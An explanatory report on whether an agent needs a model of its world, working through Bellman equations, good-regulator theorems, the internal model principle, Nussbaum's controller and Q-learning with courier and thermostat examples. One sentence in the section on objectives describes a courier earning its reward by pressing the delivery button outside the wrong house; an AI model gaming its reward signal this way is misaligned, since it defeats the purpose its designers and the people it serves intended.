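# Whether an agent pursuing a given objective needs a model of its world

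## The question and the terms it needs

In artificial intelligence, an *agent* is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Thermostats and chess programs are both agents. An agent's *environment* is everything it observes and acts on, including the rules by which those things change. Its *policy* is the rule that gives its action in each situation, and its *objective* is whatever its designer built it to maximise or achieve. Most of the theory of agents comes from control engineering and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent uses the rewards its actions bring to learn to act better.

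The instruction "deliver the parcel" does not specify which bridges are open, because an objective does not describe the world. This raises the question of whether the designer of an agent must also supply an account of how the environment works and, if the designer supplies none, whether the agent must learn one or can do well without it. A separate question is what else the designer must decide before there is a definite answer to what the agent should do. For example, a programmer who gives a program the rules of chess has supplied a complete account of the game, so the program does not need to learn one, but the programmer must still decide whether a win in ten moves is better than a win in fifty.

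The account can cover laws other than those of physics. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the laws that environments obey into physical, digital, social and scientific ones. The laws that matter for a program that navigates websites concern permissions and error codes, while those that matter for a program that negotiates concern beliefs and norms. Beliefs and norms are hard to specify because what people believe about a situation is part of the situation. In this report, the "physics" of an environment includes all four kinds of law.

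"World model" is a loose term too. A computer-vision researcher may judge a world model by how good its generated video looks, as Chu and colleagues point out, while a reinforcement-learning researcher judges it by whether the agent does its task better. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, takes a broad view, in which a model captures the aspects of an environment that are useful for its purpose and need not reproduce every detail. This report uses an equally broad sense, in which a *world model* is information from which the agent, or someone inspecting the agent, could predict the results of actions, exactly or approximately. Zhu reserves the term for learned models, but here it also covers rules written by a programmer.

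A model can also be *implicit*, meaning that no designer built it in, but it is present in a trained system's internal workings or an observer can recover it from the system's choices. Implicit models make the question much harder, because an engineer can easily check whether she wrote a model into a program but needs an experiment or a proof to establish whether one formed during training.

### States, values and the Bellman equation

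The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. A *state* s describes the environment at one moment in enough detail that knowing more of the past would not improve a forecast of what comes next. In each state, the agent picks an *action* a. The *transition probabilities* P(s′|s,a) give the chance of each possible next state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s. The *reward function* R(s,a) gives the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s.

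The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over time, so a poor first step may be worth taking if it leads somewhere good. The *value* V(s) of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards if it acts as well as possible, with later rewards usually counting for less. An equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman ties the values of different states together:

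V(s) = max over a of [ R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

The equation is easiest to read from the inside out. For a given action a, the sum Σ weights the value V(s′) of each possible next state s′ by its probability P(s′|s,a), which gives the average value of the next state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, scales that average down because it lies in the future. Adding the immediate reward R(s,a) gives the worth of action a, and "max" selects the action with the greatest worth. Although V appears on both sides, the optimal values are the only ones that satisfy the equation, as Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning*.

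In this equation, R represents the objective and P represents the world. Chu and colleagues make the same distinction when they define a world model. They include the transitions in the model but not the policy, the reward or the discount factor, which use the model.

An agent that has both R and P can *plan*, that is, choose its actions by computing their predicted consequences. One method, value iteration, starts from any guess at the values, puts the guess into the right-hand side of the equation, takes the result as the next guess and repeats. Each pass shrinks the largest remaining error to at most γ times its previous size, so with γ at 0.9, 44 passes bring the error below one per cent of what it was. An agent with a perfect model can still be unable to compute what to do, because the work grows with the number of states, and an environment that takes twenty yes-or-no features to describe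 has more than a million of them.

P is often unknown. The agent can then estimate the transitions from what it observes and plan with the estimate, which makes it *model-based*. A *model-free* method instead improves the policy, or a table of values, directly by trial and error. Zhu concludes that an explicit model of the transitions can help but is not always necessary.

### A courier with two routes

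A courier has to get a parcel across a river. The bridge gets it there on time with probability 0.7. An on-time delivery is worth 10 and a failed one is worth 0. The road by the ford is certain but slow, and taking it is worth 6. In the equation, the courier has two actions in the starting state, and neither brings any reward until the trip ends, so R is 0 for both. The trip is a single step, so γ can be 1. The possible end states have values 10, 0 and 6. The bridge is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 and the road is worth 6, so the courier should take the bridge.

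The payoffs alone do not determine which route is better. If the bridge worked only half the time, it would be worth 5, and the road would be the better choice. The courier's choice therefore has to reflect the bridge's reliability somehow. A designer might build in the figure 0.7, or the courier might estimate it by counting successes. The courier might also store no figure for reliability and only keep a running average of the payoff from each route, 7 for the bridge and 6 for the road. All these couriers take the bridge every morning, so an observer could not tell them apart.

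Then the customer starts charging 5 for every failed delivery. The bridge is now worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5, and the road is the better route. A courier with a model changes one entry, recomputes, and takes the road the same morning. The courier with running averages cannot recompute, because its figure of 7 does not separate successes from failures. It has to keep crossing the bridge until failed deliveries lower the average. If it moves its stored figure a tenth of the way towards each new payoff, the expected figure drops below 6 only after the eleventh crossing.

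*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (2015), a study of the two-step task that psychologists use to distinguish model-based from model-free strategies, describes the general trade-off between them. A model lets an agent work out what a change implies for situations it has not revisited, but doing so is slow and takes a lot of computation. Model-free learning is quick and takes little computation when the agent acts, but it discards information about which outcomes followed which actions.

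The model helps here because the courier heard about the new charge, and the charge did not change the bridge's reliability. If the bridge had become less reliable, the stored 0.7 would have been out of date, and even the courier with a model would have needed new experience.

The division between R and P separates the objective from the world cleanly only when the designer attaches rewards to outcomes. Murphy defines R(s,a) as an average over the states that might follow the action, so a designer could instead have entered 7 as the reward for choosing the bridge and 6 as the reward for choosing the road. The agent would behave identically, but the 0.7 would then be part of the reward function, which would seem to state only the objective while also including a fact about the world.

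### Three grades of model

The courier's model could in principle be a complete physical description of the crossing, including the steel, the river level and the habits of other drivers. A model of the task's rules is far smaller, containing only the possible outcomes of each route and their probabilities. The original choice requires even less, because the courier only has to rank the routes correctly. The bridge is the better choice whenever its chance of success is above 0.6, so a courier who puts the chance at 0.95 is badly wrong about the bridge but still chooses correctly every day.

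The problem arises when the payoffs change. Once the charge applies, the bridge is worth taking only if crossing it succeeds at least about 73 per cent of the time.

| Believed chance that the bridge succeeds | Bridge's worth, no charge | Choice | Bridge's worth, charge of 5 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 5.5 | road (wrong) | 3.25 | road |
| 0.65 | 6.5 | bridge | 4.75 | road |
| 0.70 (true) | 7 | bridge | 5.5 | road |
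| 0.95 | 9.5 | bridge (right by luck) | 9.25 | bridge (wrong) |

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) made a closely related idea exact. Two models are *value equivalent* for a given set of policies and set of value functions if they give the same result in the Bellman update for every policy and value function in those sets. The Bellman update is the calculation on the right-hand side of the equation, with the policy's own action in place of the best one. Value equivalence to the true environment requires more than a correct ranking, since the numbers have to match, but much less than a fully accurate model.

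Suppose the bridge can fail in two ways: the parcel arrives late, or it ends up in the river. If both outcomes are worth 0, a model can split the 0.3 between them in any way without affecting any value. If a lost parcel is instead worth -5 and a late one is still worth 0, only the correct split gives the correct value for the bridge. Grimm and colleagues prove in general that requiring agreement on more policies or value functions can never enlarge the set of acceptable models, and that only the perfect model is acceptable once the requirement covers all policies and all functions. They also bound how many numbers in the model remain free as value functions are added. With ten states and two actions, the transition probabilities contain 180 free numbers. Agreement on five independent value functions, for both actions, leaves at most 100 of them free, and agreement on ten leaves none.

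They conclude that the usual way to learn a model, fitting the observed transitions as closely as possible, can fail when the model is too simple to represent the true environment. The closest fit may get the values wrong even though another model, no more complex, would have got them right. That is a good argument against insisting on accurate physics when the agent's memory and computing are limited. But as the courier example shows, a model tailored to one set of payoffs may be useless when the payoffs change, so how good a model has to be depends heavily on how many different objectives it will have to serve.

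### What the objective leaves open

Even with a fixed reward and a perfect model, the designer still has choices to make, most obviously the discount factor, γ. Murphy gives the example of an agent on a short column of squares. The agent earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the bottom and nothing anywhere else, and only γ changes between cases. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the agent has no reason to prefer either direction unless the goal is the next square. With γ at 1, moving up and moving down from the middle square are equally good, because the agent can always turn round and reach the goal later. With γ at 0.9, moving down from the middle is worth 0.9 and moving up about 0.73, so the agent heads straight for the goal.

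The designer also decides what the agent can observe. A robot in a maze may see only the corridor in front of it, and a door it sees may look the same as doors elsewhere. It then has to keep a probability for each place it might be and revise these with each observation. Murphy calls the exact version of this calculation "wildly intractable", even for an agent that has the full rules of its environment.

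An agent that has to learn those rules starts with a *prior*, the probabilities it assigns to possible worlds before it has any evidence. Two couriers with the same objective, in the same world, can act differently because their priors differ. Suppose both are new to the town, face the original payoffs with no charge for failure, and look only at the day's expected payoff. One starts out believing that the bridge works half the time, takes the road every morning, and never finds out otherwise. The other starts with a probability of 0.65, tries the bridge, and begins to learn how reliable it is.

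Finally, an objective can be a *reward signal*, a number that the agent receives as it acts, or a *utility function*, which assigns numbers to outcomes whether or not the agent ever learns of them. A courier that is rewarded when an app registers a delivery can get the reward by pressing the button outside the wrong house. It would gain nothing by doing this if it had a utility function over where parcels end up. But as with any objective about physical things, the designer would then need a description of the world that includes the things in question, here parcels and houses.

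## A thermostat: whether every good regulator is a model

A thermostat's objective is to keep a room near a set temperature. An ordinary one consists of a temperature sensor and a switch for the heater, with no obvious description of the room or the weather. Yet Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to prove that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Their proof supports a considerably weaker claim than the one in the title. They nevertheless wrote that the theorem changed model-making "from optional to compulsory", and they extended the conclusion to the brain, which they said must form models of its environment to regulate well.

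### Conant and Ashby's proof

The theorem concerns three variables. S is the state of the system, for example whether the night is freezing or mild. R is what the regulator does. Z is the outcome, here the room's temperature, which S and R together determine completely. Each state has a fixed probability, and a regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

Conant and Ashby count a regulator as optimal if it makes the *entropy* of the outcome as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

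H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Low entropy means a predictable outcome. A room that is always at 20° has an entropy of 0, one that is at 20° half the time and at 15° the other half has 1 bit, and one with four equally likely temperatures has 2 bits.

Suppose that freezing and mild nights are equally likely and that the regulator has three ways to heat the room:

| Night | Radiator at full | Radiator at half | Fan heater |
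|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | 20° | 15° | 15° |
| Mild | 25° | 20° | 20° |

One possible regulator runs the radiator at full power on 80 per cent of freezing nights and at half power on the rest. On mild nights it uses either the half-power radiator or the fan heater, with equal probability. The room is at 20° with probability 0.9 and at 15° with probability 0.1, so the entropy of its temperature is about 0.47 bits. If the regulator used full power on every freezing night, the entropy would be 0.

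The general proof works the same way. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes produced two different outcomes from the same state. It could shift a little probability from the outcome that is less common overall to the one that is more common. Making two probabilities more unequal always lowers the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator must therefore produce only one outcome from each state.

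An optimal regulator may still vary its actions in a given state, as long as they all lead to the same outcome. On mild nights, for example, the thermostat can toss a coin to choose between the two heaters, since both bring the room to 20°. Conant and Ashby regard such variation as needless complexity. The simplest optimal regulator responds to each state with one fixed action. Its behaviour is then a function from states to actions, and this function is what they mean by a model.

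### Where the proof falls short of the title

Conant and Ashby concede that their theorem does not cover every good regulator. The thermostat that tosses a coin on mild nights is optimal, but it is not a model in their sense, and they call such regulators "unnecessarily complex". In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) conclude that Conant and Ashby did not prove what their title claims, and credit John Baez (2016) and John Wentworth (2021) with noticing this earlier in blog posts.

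A more serious problem is how little "model" means here. The proof describes a regulator by its response to the state S, so it assumes that the regulator can see S. A device that reads the weather and responds to it does not have to reconstruct or predict anything. Its response does not have to carry any information about the weather either. If a deep cellar stays at 12° in any weather when left alone, the simplest optimal regulator does nothing every night. Doing nothing is a constant function of the weather, so the idle regulator qualifies as a model of the weather even though nobody could learn anything about the weather by watching it.

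Low entropy is also an odd standard of success. Conant and Ashby begin with a set of good outcomes, such as the hunter's shot hitting the pheasant, but their proof uses low entropy as the standard instead. A thermostat that reliably heated the room to 40° would be optimal by that standard. This matters less than it may seem, because a designer who wants a particular temperature can judge regulators by another measure, as in Wentworth's version of the theorem.

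Finally, a real thermostat measures the temperature of the room, which is the outcome it is meant to control, rather than the weather. Conant and Ashby discuss this *error-controlled* regulation and consider it primitive, because the regulator can respond only after something has gone wrong. They contrast it with a cow in icy air, whose skin senses the cold and whose body generates heat before its blood has cooled at all. They maintain that their theorem covers both kinds, but their proof makes the action a direct response to S, which describes the cow's skin much better than it describes a thermostat.

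*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), a paper on how to define world models in trained networks, credits Conant and Ashby with the inspiring idea of defining a model by a structural match, but judges their premises highly unlikely to hold in real settings. Their proof does establish that a regulator with a full view of the state gains nothing by acting at random, which is useful to know but gives no reason to build a model.

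### Wentworth's repair: store now, learn the task later

Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, repaired the theorem in 2021 by changing what information the regulator receives and when. He also replaced low entropy as the goal with high expected utility, which is the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

Wentworth starts with a regulator that sees only an input X, from which it can infer the state S imperfectly. The best action then depends on X only through the probabilities that X gives to the possible states. If two inputs give the same probabilities, the decision problem is the same, and the simplest optimal regulator responds to both in the same way. Such a regulator behaves as if it had worked out the probabilities and discarded the input. A lookup table from inputs to actions could still behave this way, so Wentworth adds a delay.

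In the new setting, the regulator first receives X and decides what to store. Later it receives a second input, Y, which determines the task, and it chooses its action using Y and what it stored. For example, a controller might decide each night whether to preheat a greenhouse. A frost costs 10 if the greenhouse is unheated, and preheating prevents the damage but costs that night's electricity price. If the chance of frost is p, preheating is worth it when the price is below 10p. The controller gets its weather reading in the evening but learns the price only at midnight, when the reading is no longer available.

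Suppose readings A and B each imply a 0.3 chance of frost and reading C implies 0.6. How much the controller has to store depends on the prices it may face:

- If the price is always 2, it should preheat after every one of these readings, so it can store nothing.
- If the price is sometimes 5, it should preheat after C but not after A or B, so it has to store enough to tell C from the others.
- If the price can be anything between 0 and 10, then for any two different chances of frost there is some price at which the right decisions differ. The stored note must then fix the chance of frost exactly.

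Even in the last case, the controller doesn't need to store whether the reading was A or B, because the difference doesn't matter, whatever the price is.

Wentworth's theorem generalises this example. It assumes that the regulator is optimal, that it stores no more information than it needs, and that whenever two inputs imply different probabilities for S, at least one task requires different actions for them. Under these assumptions, the regulator stores the same thing for two inputs exactly when they imply the same probabilities for S. If the probabilities differ, some task requires different actions, and the regulator can only act differently if its memory differs. If the probabilities are the same, no task requires the regulator to distinguish the inputs, so it doesn't store the difference.

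This is a much better reason to speak of a model, since the contents of memory now have to track the state of the world. The memory may use any code that preserves every difference in the probabilities. The result also fits the courier example, where running averages were adequate for one set of payoffs but useless when the customer changed them. The idea that varied tasks require a model also appears in theorems about agents with many goals.

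The theorem's assumptions are strong, though. A controller that is good but not optimal, or that has more memory than it needs, can store something quite different. Even when the assumptions hold, the memory contains only an estimate of the present state. The rules by which the state changes, including the effect of the heater, are implicit in how the controller uses that estimate. Someone who could read only the memory could learn the chance of frost but not what preheating does to a greenhouse.

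Wentworth left open whether the simpler result, for a regulator with imperfect information and no delay, also holds when the aim is low entropy. That case is harder because the entropy depends on all the outcomes together, so the best response to one reading can depend on the responses to the others. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves the result for this case.

### Beliefs that an observer attributes

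Virgo and colleagues take a different approach and prove a theorem that applies to every successful regulator, including a thermostat that senses only the room. But the model in their theorem depends partly on how an observer interprets the regulator.

In this setup, the agent and its environment are two machines that move in discrete steps without randomness. At each step the agent's internal state fixes its action, the environment changes and sends back a sensor reading, and the reading changes the agent's state. An observer chooses a *good set* of joint states of agent and environment. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a *regulating set*, which is a collection of joint states that the pair never leaves once it is inside.

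Suppose a thermostat controls the heater in a room that warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The sensor reports "cold" at 19° or below, "warm" at 21° or above, and nothing in between. "Cold" turns the switch on, "warm" turns it off, and with no report it stays as it is. The good set is every joint state with the room between 19° and 21°. If the room and thermostat start in any row of the following table, they cycle through all four rows forever, so the rows form a regulating set.

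| Switch now | Room now | Room next | Switch next |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | 19° | 20° | on |
| on | 20° | 21° | off |
| off | 21° | 20° | off |
| off | 20° | 19° | on |

The observer can now use the table to attribute beliefs to the thermostat. When the switch is on, the room is at 19° or 20°, so the observer attributes the belief that the room is at one of those two temperatures. When the switch is off, the attributed belief is that the room is at 20° or 21°.

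These beliefs also change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who knew that the room was at 19° or 20°, and that the heater was on, would expect 20° or 21° next. If they then heard "warm", they would conclude that it was 21°, which matches the belief attributed to the switched-off thermostat. If they heard nothing, they would conclude that it was exactly 20°, whereas the thermostat, which stays on, is attributed the vaguer belief "19° or 20°". Virgo and colleagues' definition lets an agent forget information in this way, as long as it never rules out the truth.

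Whenever an agent keeps its environment within the good set, the theorem guarantees that an observer can assign the agent beliefs that update consistently and always imply that its goal is met. The converse also holds, so describing an agent as regulating successfully is equivalent to describing it as having such beliefs. The theorem doesn't require the agent to perform optimally, be the simplest possible regulator, or see the whole state.

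The theorem is so broad that it implies little about any particular regulator. Virgo and colleagues apply it to a doorstop, which has a single state and holds a door open merely by being there. An observer can attribute to it an unchanging belief that the door is in an acceptable position. They call this interpretation trivial and contrast it with that of a detective, whose attributed beliefs would change with every clue. Their theorem does not measure how much a given system differs from the doorstop in this respect, and they leave removing trivial components to future work.

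The thermostat is similar to the doorstop. Its switch carries some information, since anyone who knows the set-up can use it to narrow the temperature down to two values. But the thermostat does not contain the rule that the heater adds a degree per step. The observer supplied that rule when drawing up the table. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice to engineers that a designer must begin by building a model. Virgo and colleagues' proof applies only to systems without randomness, and they do not think it obviously extends to random ones.

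### The internal model principle

Control engineers also have a theorem, the *internal model principle*, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. It requires the controller to reproduce part of the world, though that part is not the room.

Let x be the room's temperature in degrees above the target, so that x is also the error. The room obeys

x′ = −x + u + d

where x′ is the rate at which x changes, u is the heating (or cooling, if negative) that the controller applies, and d is a disturbance from outside, for example the heat from a rack of computers. The term −x means that the room drifts back towards the target when nothing else acts on it.

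Suppose d is 4. A *proportional* controller pushes back in proportion to the error, say with u = −3x. The equation becomes x′ = −4x + 4, and the room settles where the right-hand side is zero, at x = 1. It stays a degree too warm because the controller cools only when there is an error. Raising the multiplier on the error, called the gain, from 3 to 39 reduces the error to 0.1, but no finite gain brings it to zero. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, describes it as the classical position that error feedback alone can shrink the final error only if the gain is high.

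Now add a quantity z that accumulates the error over time, so that z′ = x, and set u = −3x − z. While the room is too warm, z grows and adds more cooling. The system can come to rest only when z stops changing, which requires x = 0, and then z must equal 4 to cancel the disturbance. The system does settle there, with no error left.

A designer who knew that d was 4 could have written u = −3x − 4, without z. That controller fails if someone switches off half the computers. The integrator adjusts to any constant disturbance, and it also works if the designer is wrong about the room. If the room loses heat twice as fast, so that −x becomes −2x, the error still goes to zero and z still ends at 4.

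When the error is zero, z′ = 0, so z stays constant. A constant disturbance obeys the same equation, d′ = 0, and this shared equation is the internal model. *Regulation without calibration* (2025) describes it as a model that can generate any constant signal, and notes that, according to regulation theory, a regulator needs this model to cancel such signals and that having it is often sufficient.

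A disturbance that follows a different law requires a different model. Suppose sunlight replaces the computers and d = 4 sin t. The same controller now leaves an error of sin t, so the temperature swings indefinitely between one degree too warm and one degree too cold. To remove this error, the controller needs an oscillator with the same frequency as the sun's effect, as *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) explains in its account of the principle. If the designer does not know the frequency, the controller can try to learn it, but it then treats the frequency as an unknown constant, which is again a model in which a quantity does not change.

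In his 2018 proof, Wonham assumes that the whole system settles down, that regulation is perfect, and that outside signals affect the controller only when there is an error. Once the error is gone, the controller receives no signal and runs by itself, yet it must keep cancelling the disturbance at every moment. It can do so only if its internal state changes in step with the disturbance. Wonham also assumes that different states of the disturbance's outside source eventually affect the controller differently. The controller must therefore contain a faithful copy of the source's dynamics, with a distinct internal state for each state of the source. In a second version, he derives the feedback too, from the requirement that regulation stay perfect when the details of the system vary.

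This is a real model in at least one respect, because an engineer can read the value of the disturbance directly from z once the room has settled. But it models the source of the disturbance, and *The Algorithmic Regulator* makes clear that the principle doesn't require a comparable model of the thing under control. The designer uses knowledge of the room only to ensure the whole system is stable, and the integrator would be the same in an oven or a ship's autopilot.

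The principle also depends heavily on the regulation being perfect. An owner who can tolerate an error of one degree can use u = −3x, which has no memory. For nonlinear systems, according to *The Algorithmic Regulator*, the guarantees usually cover only part of the range of states, and an internal model is not always necessary. Even where the theorem applies, people can easily read too much into its name. *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanatory essay, describes the abstract version as a statement about two systems that evolve together, one of which runs on its own. The two match at some level of detail, but calling one of them a controller and the match a model is an interpretation. Wonham himself wrote that the principle represents only a primitive kind of intelligence and leaves learning and adaptation open.

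### Nussbaum's controller

The integral controller contains no figure for how fast the room loses heat, but its designer had to know that a positive u warms the room. If an electrician swaps the wiring of the heater and the cooler, the controller heats a room that is already too warm, and the temperature keeps rising. A controller would seem to need at least one fact about its world, the direction in which its actions work.

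A controller sets u in the system x′ = ax + bu, where a and b are constants and b is not zero. The designer does not know a or b, and wants the controller to bring x to zero from any starting point. If a is positive, x grows unless the controller stops it. *Funnel control* (Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan, 2023) begins its survey of adaptive control with the case in which the designer knows that b is positive. The rule u = −kx then works for any gain k above a/b, but the designer cannot compute a/b. The designer can instead let the gain grow while x is not zero, with k′ = x². The gain eventually passes a/b, x then shrinks to zero, and k levels off.

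If b is negative, this rule makes things worse, and does so faster as the gain grows. The control theorist A. S. Morse conjectured that no smooth adaptive controller could stabilise all such systems without being given the sign of b. The mathematician Roger Nussbaum disproved this in 1983, as *Funnel control of nonlinear systems* (2020) recounts.

Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2025), in *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback*, give Nussbaum's strategy in a simple form:

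u = N(k)x,  k′ = x²

The number k again grows whenever there is an error, but the gain is now N(k) rather than k itself. The function N alternates between positive and negative values in ever larger swings, as k² cos k does. The controller in effect pushes in one direction, then in the other with more force, and keeps alternating until a push in the right direction is strong enough to bring x down. As x approaches zero, k stops growing and the gain stops changing.

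The proof that it must stop takes only a few lines. The rate of change of x² is 2xx′, which equals 2(a + bN(k))x². Since x² is k′, this is 2(a + bN(k))k′, and both sides can be added up over time. If k starts at 0 and x starts at x₀, the result is

x² = x₀² + 2k [a + b × (average of N between 0 and k)]

Nussbaum's condition on N requires this average to reach arbitrarily large positive and negative values as k grows. If k grew without limit, b times the average would at some point be negative enough to outweigh everything else on the right, whatever the sign of b. That would make x² negative, which is impossible, so k stays bounded. Because k is the running total of x², the total error is finite, and x goes to zero.

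The condition must apply to the average of N, not just to N. The function k sin k also swings ever more widely between positive and negative values, but its average stays roughly between −1 and 1, so it does not qualify. With a = 2 and b = 1, a controller using k sin k would let x grow forever.

The equation also shows how large the error can grow when the controller doesn't know the sign of b. Suppose a = 1, x₀ = 1 and N(k) = k² cos k. If b is 1, the error rises to about 2.3 before it dies away, and the gain ends near −7. If b is −1, the gain's first large swing is in the wrong direction. The error reaches about 7.1 before the next swing corrects it, and the gain ends near +37. A thermostat that worked this way could overheat the house before correcting for reversed wiring. Brogliato (1992) calls the transient behaviour of such schemes "quite violent" and treats it as their main drawback.

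Nussbaum's result does not contradict the internal model principle, because his system has no outside disturbance whose source the controller could copy. He removed the assumption that the controller is given the sign of b, which determines which way its actions work, and in a sense the controller acquires this knowledge. When a is positive, the final gain must have the opposite sign to b, so an engineer can find the sign of b by inspecting the controller afterwards. But the controller never estimates b, and its final state reveals neither a nor the size of b. In the terms of the opening section, the controller has a very small implicit model.

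The controller also relies on much that its designer did know. The proof assumes that the system has exactly the form x′ = ax + bu, with a single changing quantity x and constant a and b, that the controller measures x without error, and that it can apply as much force as the gain requires. A disturbance can upset even the milder scheme in which the designer knows the sign. In an example from the *Funnel control* survey, x still goes to zero under a disturbance that approaches 3, but the gain grows without limit, because a controller without an integrator needs an ever higher gain to keep reducing the error. The survey's remedy is to stop raising the gain whenever the error is within a chosen tolerance, which gives up perfect regulation.

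Errors in the assumed form of the system can be worse. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, examined the adaptive controllers then in use, which adjusted their own parameters but assumed the form of the system. They studied what would happen if the real system also had fast dynamics that the designer had left out, or if unmeasured disturbances affected its output, and found two places in the adaptive loop where the amplification had no upper limit. A designer can let the controller handle the unknown numbers in an equation, but choosing the equation still means assuming something about how the world works.

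## Q-learning: finding good actions by trial and error

The designer of Nussbaum's controller had to know the form of the equation that governed the system, but not the numbers in it. *Q-learning*, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 doctoral thesis, does not require even the form. The agent keeps a table of guesses about how good each action is and updates it after each action according to what happens. *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) describes the method as a way for agents to learn to act optimally "without requiring them to build maps" of their surroundings.

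### The update rule

The table entry Q(s,a) estimates the total discounted reward that follows if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. This is the quantity inside the "max" in the Bellman equation. An agent with correct entries could act optimally by taking the action with the highest number in the row for its current state.

Each time the agent takes an action a in state s, it receives a reward r and arrives in some state s′. It then changes one entry:

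Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max over b of Q(s′,b) ]

The bracketed term is a new estimate of the action's value. It adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the new state. The agent uses the highest entry in the new state's row as that state's value. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one.

The Bellman equation weights every possible next state by its probability, P(s′|s,a). The Q-learning rule replaces this weighted sum with the single next state that occurred. The agent does not need to know the probabilities because they already determine how often each next state occurs, so a next state with probability 0.7 turns up in about 70 per cent of the updates. The courier's entry for the bridge moves towards 10 on about seven mornings in ten and towards 0 on the others, so with a small α it hovers around 7. Q-learning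 thus extends the courier's earlier method of running averages to tasks with many steps, where the reward may come long after the action that earned it.

Suppose an agent goes from a start to a junction and from the junction to a goal, where it receives a reward of 10. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, with every estimate starting at 0. On the first run, the step to the junction brings no reward and the junction's estimate is still 0, so the estimate for the start stays at 0. The step to the goal brings a reward of 10, so the estimate for the junction moves halfway there, to 5. On the second run, the estimate for the start becomes 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5) = 2.25, and the estimate for the junction becomes 7.5.

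| Runs completed | Estimate at the start | Estimate at the junction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| 10 | 8.90 | 9.99 |
| Correct value | 9 | 10 |

With each run, the reward affects the estimate for one step further back. On a chain of fifty steps, the estimate for the first step would stay at zero until the fiftieth run. An agent with a model of the chain could compute every value in one backward pass before it had moved.

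Like the courier's running averages, the finished table is not a model, because an entry of 10 at the junction could come from a guaranteed 10 or from a 50% chance of 20 and otherwise nothing.

### When the estimates converge

Watkins and Dayan proved that the estimates converge to the correct values with probability 1, under these conditions:

- The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, and the rewards are bounded.
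- The agent stores a separate entry for every pair of state and action.
- For each entry, the learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

The condition on the learning rates lets an estimate move any distance from a bad first guess while the effect of chance dies away. A rate of 1/(n+1) on the nth update meets this condition. For the courier, it makes the estimate an ordinary average, with the initial guess counted as one more observation. A constant rate of 0.5 fails the condition because the sum of its squares grows by 0.25 with every update. This caused no problem on the chain, where nothing is random. On the bridge, however, an estimate of exactly 7 would fall to 3.5 after one failed delivery, and the courier would switch to the road.

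*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the ability to adapt to changes on the fly among the advantages of model-free methods, but shrinking learning rates that meet the theorem's condition remove much of that advantage. Suppose the bridge's reliability drops from 0.7 to 0.5 after a thousand crossings. An ordinary average takes about another thousand crossings to fall from 7 to below the road's 6. With a constant rate of 0.1, the expected estimate falls below 6 after seven crossings.

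Watkins and Dayan call it the most important condition that the agent keep trying every action forever. They admit that this may seem strong, but argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy in a random environment under a weaker condition. The actions the agent tries need not be ones it rates as good. Q-learning is *off-policy*, meaning, as Singh et al. explain, that it can update its estimates using actions other than those the agent actually takes. A courier can therefore keep testing the worse route without spoiling its estimate of the best plan.

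The convergence proof requires a separate table entry for every state-action pair, so it does not cover most modern systems, which replace the table with a neural network. Watkins showed in 1989 that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly without a table. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) reviews later proofs that allow more general patterns of updating and give rates of convergence.

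Watkins and Dayan's proof uses a model, though the agent never has it. They imagine writing each step of the agent's experience on a card, with the state, the action, the reward, the next state and the learning rate α, and stacking the cards with the newest on top. The stack defines an artificial world. To take an action there, a player searches down from the top for a card with the same state and action, then tosses a coin that comes up heads with probability α. On heads, the player collects the card's reward, moves to its next state and continues with the cards below. On tails, the player throws the card away and keeps searching. A player who reaches the bottom card receives the agent's initial guess of the action's value in that state.

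The agent's table after n steps contains exactly the correct values for the game with n cards. As the stack grows, the game's transition probabilities and rewards approach those of the real environment, so the values in the table approach the correct values for that environment.

A Q-learning agent could store its past experience and reuse it. Watkins and Dayan point out that replaying old experience infinitely often amounts to computing the best actions for the sample of the world that the agent has seen. A model-based learner does the same when it plans with estimated probabilities, so they conclude that the two approaches lie on a continuum. A Q-learner with a large memory of past episodes is therefore closer to having a model than one would expect from its update rule.

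### What the designer still supplies

A designer who uses Q-learning doesn't specify transition probabilities but does have to choose the states, and that choice can contain a good deal of knowledge about the world. Suppose 60 per cent of days are dry, and the bridge succeeds 90 per cent of the time on dry days and 40 per cent on wet ones, or 70 per cent overall. A courier that cannot observe the weather learns that the bridge is worth 7 a day on average and always takes it. A designer who suspects that rain matters, even without knowing these probabilities, can add the weather to the state. The courier then learns that the bridge is worth 9 on dry days and 4 on wet ones, takes the road when it rains, and earns 7.8 a day on average.

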